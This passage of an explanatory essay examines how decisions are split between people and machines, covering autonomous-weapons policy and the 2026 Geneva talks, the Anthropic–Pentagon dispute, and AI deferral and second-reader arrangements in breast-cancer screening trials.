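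It is harder to judge whether machines would commit fewer atrocities than soldiers. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers. A machine would not have killed them out of rage. But the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between some of the soldiers and a group of villagers, and told his crew to open fire on the soldiers if they attacked. An army of machines would refuse to carry out a massacre only if someone designed it to, and a government that wanted a massacre could remove that safeguard. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) describes the fear that somebody could program a swarm of drones to kill everyone carrying a poster or speaking a certain language. Arkin's argument is therefore strongest for an army whose commanders want to obey the law but whose soldiers sometimes don't.

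Nobody has yet shown that autonomous weapons are more precise than people. Waymo can count its cars' crashes over millions of similar miles, but weapons are harder to assess because wars are rare, secret and different from one another. The enemy also studies the weapon and tries to fool it, so its good performance one month may be a poor guide to how it performs the next.

### American policy and nuclear weapons

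The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. Its 2023 version says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons must undergo realistic testing, and many need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. Some operator-supervised defences against sudden attacks are exempt from needing this approval.

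The directive does not require a human in the loop. American officials have explained that the appropriate level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. When a ship is under missile attack, the captain's decision to switch on its defences may be enough. This flexibility makes sense, but it leaves outsiders with almost no way to test whether a commander's judgement was "appropriate". A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a city could claim to have exercised appropriate judgement by choosing the area and the hour. The directive is also about weapons, so it largely does not apply to a list of recommended targets for ordinary missiles.

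The commitments on nuclear weapons are more definite. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. Their agreement covers the decision to launch but not the warnings that inform it, so a president who decided in person, with ten minutes left and a false alarm on the screen, would comply with it. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 went further by promising a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing such decisions as well as carrying them out. Those actions include assessing missile warnings, which was Petrov's job.

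### The talks in Geneva

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, as well as any that target human beings directly. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) presents these rules as a way to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

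The second ban treats weapons that target people differently from those that target objects such as tanks, although attacking a tank also kills the people inside. A tank is nearly always a military target, but a person's status can change in a moment. It is illegal to attack soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told WGCU that current technology does not understand signs of surrender or injury as a human does. Gisel adds that a soldier may surrender after somebody has activated the weapon but before it fires. Weapons that attack only objects can also endanger civilians. Gisel describes munitions that circle in search of an enemy radar and dive onto it, although the radar may be on a building that civilians also use.

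States have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. In October 2026, 163 states backed a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The convention's members began their five-yearly review conference in Geneva on 16 November. Campaigners wanted the meeting to set a one-year deadline for negotiating a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

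InfoCom's Greek-language *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The United States had proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines. Decisions need the consent of all 128 members, and delegates were still arguing over a few words after four in the morning on 21 November.

They agreed that a group of government experts would develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The UN secretary-general had asked for a finished treaty by the end of 2026, but it will not be ready by then.

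Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere. States frustrated by the same need for consensus wrote the 1997 treaty against landmines outside the UN process. The United States never joined it, but over time it stopped deploying such mines and reduced its stocks. A treaty on autonomous weapons might have a similar influence even if the main producers didn't join. However, it is much harder to prove that a drone chose its own target than to see that an army has laid a minefield, because a drone that chooses its own targets may differ from one that doesn't by only one line of software.

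### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over whether a company that supplies AI may set its own limits on military use. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to give about three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government then briefly banned the company, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*.

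Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He did not claim that such weapons would always be wrong, so better test results could in principle resolve his objection. Pentagon officials said that they did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, and that a supplier should not dictate how the military may lawfully use what it buys.

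The Pentagon has a point about authority, because voters can remove a government that fights badly but not a company's chief executive. However, a manufacturer often knows best where its product fails, and nobody expects it to sell a component for a use it considers unsafe. The disagreement would matter less if the law defined "appropriate" human judgement, because the company and the military could then both refer to the same rule.

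Anthropic's refusal had a limited effect on what the military could obtain. Engadget reports that SpaceXAI agreed in February to let the military use the Grok model, and that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon made their own agreements in May. Keating notes that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September to oversee the use of drones and AI.

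## Ways to divide a decision between person and machine

In most of the examples so far, a machine makes a recommendation and a person approves or rejects it, often badly. A hospital or an army can also divide the work by splitting cases between the person and the machine, changing who decides first, or giving the machine a different job.

### Passing on the hard cases

A machine can settle the clear cases and leave the rest to a person. Computer scientists call this deferral. The program gives each answer a confidence score, and the people who run it choose the threshold above which answers take effect.

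Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, 900 of them easy and 100 hard. A program misreads 1% of the easy scans and 25% of the hard ones. A doctor misreads only 15% of the hard scans, but 5% of the easy ones because there are so many of them.

| Who decides | Errors on easy scans | Errors on hard scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Program alone | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| Program takes the easy scans, doctor the hard ones | 9 | 15 | 24 |
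| Program passes on 100 scans at random | 12.6 | 24 | 36.6 |

The third arrangement is the best because the doctor and the program each do the part they are better at. The doctor also never reviews the program's answers to the easy scans, so she can't change correct ones to wrong ones, as she might if she had to approve everything.

The gain depends on the program being less confident about the hard scans. If it passes on 100 scans at random, 90 of them will be easy ones that it would have read better than the doctor, and the program alone would make fewer errors. Each hard scan it passes on prevents 0.10 errors on average (25% − 15%), and each easy one adds 0.04 (5% − 1%). If *h* of the 100 scans are hard, the total is 38 − 0.14*h*, which is below the program's own total of 34 only if *h* is at least 29. A program that is confidently wrong about hard cases will pass on too few of them, however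 good its average accuracy. Language models may therefore be poor candidates, since those that Wang and colleagues tested were far too confident on difficult questions.

Even when deferral works, the nine errors among the 900 easy scans go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. Checking a random 100 of these scans would find one error on average. Buijsman describes a health insurer that regularly does this kind of check. Its program pays claims that score high enough, and employees decide the rest without its help. Because only a person can refuse a claim, this division would also fit California's law on refusing care.

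### Deferral in breast screening

In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI program scored every mammogram for risk and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. One radiologist read the images with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The program therefore determined how many radiologists read each image, but it never cleared a woman by itself.

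This arrangement found more cancers with much less reading, but that doesn't show that it missed fewer dangerous ones. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that these are typically more aggressive. The AI group had 82, 12% fewer than the 93 in the other group. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI may have made no difference. The researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the trial narrowly ruled out a larger one.

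Screening with AI also had a higher sensitivity, 80.5% against 73.8%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers. With AI, there were 6.4 screen-detected cancers and 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and 6.4 / 7.95 is 80.5%. Most of the improvement comes from the 1.4 additional cancers found per 1,000 women, because interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the additional cancers would have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed anyone. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* called the trial the first to show that AI improves outcomes for breast cancer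 patients, but these figures are not enough to support that claim.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), a Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, tested full deferral. Under its AI strategy, no radiologist read the images that the program classed as low risk, about two thirds of them. Two radiologists read the rest with the program's help. All 31,301 women also had the usual double reading, so the researchers could compare both strategies on the same images. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' work by 64% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But it raised the share of women recalled for further tests from 4.8% to 5.5%, according to Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. For each additional cancer found, about six more women without cancer had to come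 back.

The additional recalls came from the images that radiologists read with the program's help, because the program recalled nobody whose image it cleared. A hospital could therefore let the program clear the low-risk images and have radiologists read the others unaided. The trial did not test this, though, and radiologists might then miss some of the additional cancers.

The largest body of data comes from Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 462,000 women. Radiologists chose whether to use an AI program, which tagged 57% of all images as normal, but they still read every image. In the group where radiologists used the program, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 images tagged as normal. The researchers calculate that if nobody had read those images, screening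 would still have found about 17% more cancers than without AI, with 15% fewer recalls.

The 20 cancers are only the ones that a radiologist noticed. Cancers that both the program and the radiologists missed will show up later, if at all. The tag may also have made radiologists less careful, since they typically spent 16 seconds on an image with it and 30 seconds on one without a tag or an alert. When they worked without the program, they found 25 cancers in 107,164 images that it had classed as normal, which is 1.8 times the rate they found when using it. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a quick look at cases a machine has cleared may be a poor substitute for a careful check of a small sample.

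### Second opinions

A doctor can also decide first and see the machine's answer afterwards. This stops her from just adopting its answer, but she may then be reluctant to change her mind. Buijsman reports a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, saw a program's answer, and could then revise their own. The program was right 86% of the time, and people earned extra money for correct answers. When the program disagreed with them, they kept their first answer 72% of the time. They were right in 53.9% of cases, compared with 55.5% for people without the program.

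The German study had more success. If a radiologist saw nothing suspicious in an image that the program rated highly suspicious, an alert marked the spot and prompted her to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, though a second reader also checked most women's images and might have caught some of them.

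The alerts probably worked better than the advice on hotel reviews because they were rare, appearing for fewer than 1% of the women, and pointed to something the radiologist could check. Nobody yet knows whether she was right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. The alerts also can't correct her false alarms, because they appear only when she has found nothing. If she knows an alert will follow a mistake, she may read less carefully the first time.

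Another way to avoid stubbornness is to combine independent judgements, so that nobody has to change her mind. In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and a program read each image separately, and the image was examined further if either flagged it. Eisemann and colleagues report that this found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer recalls. The method helps only if the two readers make different mistakes.

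### Evidence without a verdict

Buijsman would rather not use opaque systems to answer the final question, such as whether a patient has sepsis. He argues that people need an explanation of the decision, and that a doctor can give one without being able to explain the software, as long as her decision doesn't rest on the software's answer to that question. In one of his examples, a system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty, but never predicts whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor orders the tests, interprets the results and can tell the patient's family exactly why she diagnosed sepsis.

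This would satisfy much of the demand for reasons, and it gives the doctor no verdict to follow blindly. But it requires evidence she can assess herself, such as a blood test result, rather than something like a chatbot's claim about a ship's cargo.

However, a system that chooses the tests also influences the conclusion. If it had learned the asthma rule, it might suggest fewer tests for pneumonia patients with asthma, and the doctor could then give a clear explanation of a wrong diagnosis. An omission like this is harder to notice than a bad recommendation, because nothing appears on the screen for her to question. Buijsman also accepts that doctors may lose the skill of choosing tests, though they would still practise interpreting them.

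The proposal also leaves people to combine the evidence, which the pathologists in Einhorn's study did worse than a formula. If a system's verdict would be much more accurate than the doctor's, withholding it will lead to more deaths, and someone has to decide whether the explanation is worth those deaths. Buijsman gives no figures on whether patients do better with the sepsis system, so the number of extra deaths is unknown.

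### A machine that can stop the person

Automatic emergency braking reverses the usual roles. The driver controls the car, but if the sensors detect an imminent collision and she hasn't reacted, the car brakes by itself. Unlike the German alert, it doesn't prompt her to reconsider, because there is no time.

A safety stop works only if the machine can recognise the mistake from a few measurements and has something safe to do instead. Braking is usually safe, but switching off a ventilator is not. The stop must also block correct actions very rarely, because people perform so many of them. Suppose nurses program a drug pump 100,000 times a year and enter a dangerous dose 50 times. A pump that refuses 90% of dangerous doses and 1% of safe ones will block 45 dangerous doses and about 1,000 safe ones. A short delay is worth accepting to prevent an overdose, but if more than 95% of refusals are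 mistaken, nurses will learn to get round them. If the pump refuses only one safe dose in 10,000, it will make about 10 mistaken refusals a year, and nurses will have good reason to take each refusal seriously.

A stop that acts on a false reading can be deadly if people can't overpower it, as MCAS was on the 737 MAX. A stop also does little about omissions, since a pump that blocks overdoses can't help a patient whose doctor never ordered the drug. But a stop can be useful without much understanding. Targeting software could block a strike until somebody had compared the target with a recent image. That rule might have saved the school in Minab, and the software could apply it without understanding what a school is.

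### Deciding where a system may act

Some systems act too fast or too far away for a person to take part in each decision. People can still decide whether to use them, where, for how long and against what. Waymo, for example, decides which roads its cars may use. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that for opaque military systems, the decision to deploy is the first and most important place for human judgement.

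Wood and Rebera begin with considerations that rules leave out. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier whom the law allows an army to attack, but a person might hold fire because the soldier is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. Nobody can program every such consideration, because nobody can list them all in advance. Experienced people can still recognise them, and Wood and Rebera think the same skill can help people judge machines. An officer who works with a system for a long time learns to notice when it is reaching its limits, much as an animal handler gets to know an animal. She can therefore use it responsibly even if nobody can explain its individual outputs, provided she has good judgement and a basic knowledge of what it does.

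Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. An officer should normally not deploy an opaque system, but she should consider it if she would otherwise run out of judgement for later decisions and no simpler system or colleague can take over some of the work. They imagine a commander who can handle the present threat but could not also cope with a second front. She might let an opaque system sort surveillance data or launch interceptors when certain triggers occur, and keep the other decisions for herself. The less she knows about the system, the more strictly she should limit where and when it operates. She should not use it at all without a minimal understanding of it.

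Such limits work only if what the commander knows at launch stays true until the system stops. Little is likely to change in ten minutes over empty sea, but during ten hours over a city, a soldier may surrender or a family may move into an abandoned barracks. The commander's judgement would then be based on outdated information.

There can also be good reasons to deploy a system before a person's judgement is exhausted. A captain facing ten missiles in 25 seconds needs an automatic defence even if he is well rested. Wood and Rebera first say that an opaque system may be justified if it clearly improves outcomes, but their later rule focuses on exhaustion. An officer who followed only that rule might refuse a more accurate system until she was tired, and people could die in the meantime.

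Wood and Rebera say that if a commander lacks judgement, her superiors should make the decision for her. This works if the superiors have better judgement and know her well. They also expect their rule to protect officers' skills, because an officer who delegates only when she must will keep practising. Under this rule, she should end the day with almost no judgement left, since otherwise she has delegated too much. That seems dangerous advice in a war, because the enemy may attack at midnight and exhausted people are often bad at recognising how exhausted they are.

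Wood and Rebera say the qualities they want in officers can't be quantified, so it is hard to know which officers have them. Confidence is a poor guide, as it was for the clinicians who overruled formulas. An army could at least run exercises with systems whose weaknesses the examiners know, and see which officers set limits that keep those weaknesses from causing harm.

Wood and Rebera want judgement to add to technical and legal safeguards, not replace them. They compare the layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice does no harm if the next slice covers it. The holes can still line up when every layer depends on the same information, as apparently happened at Minab.
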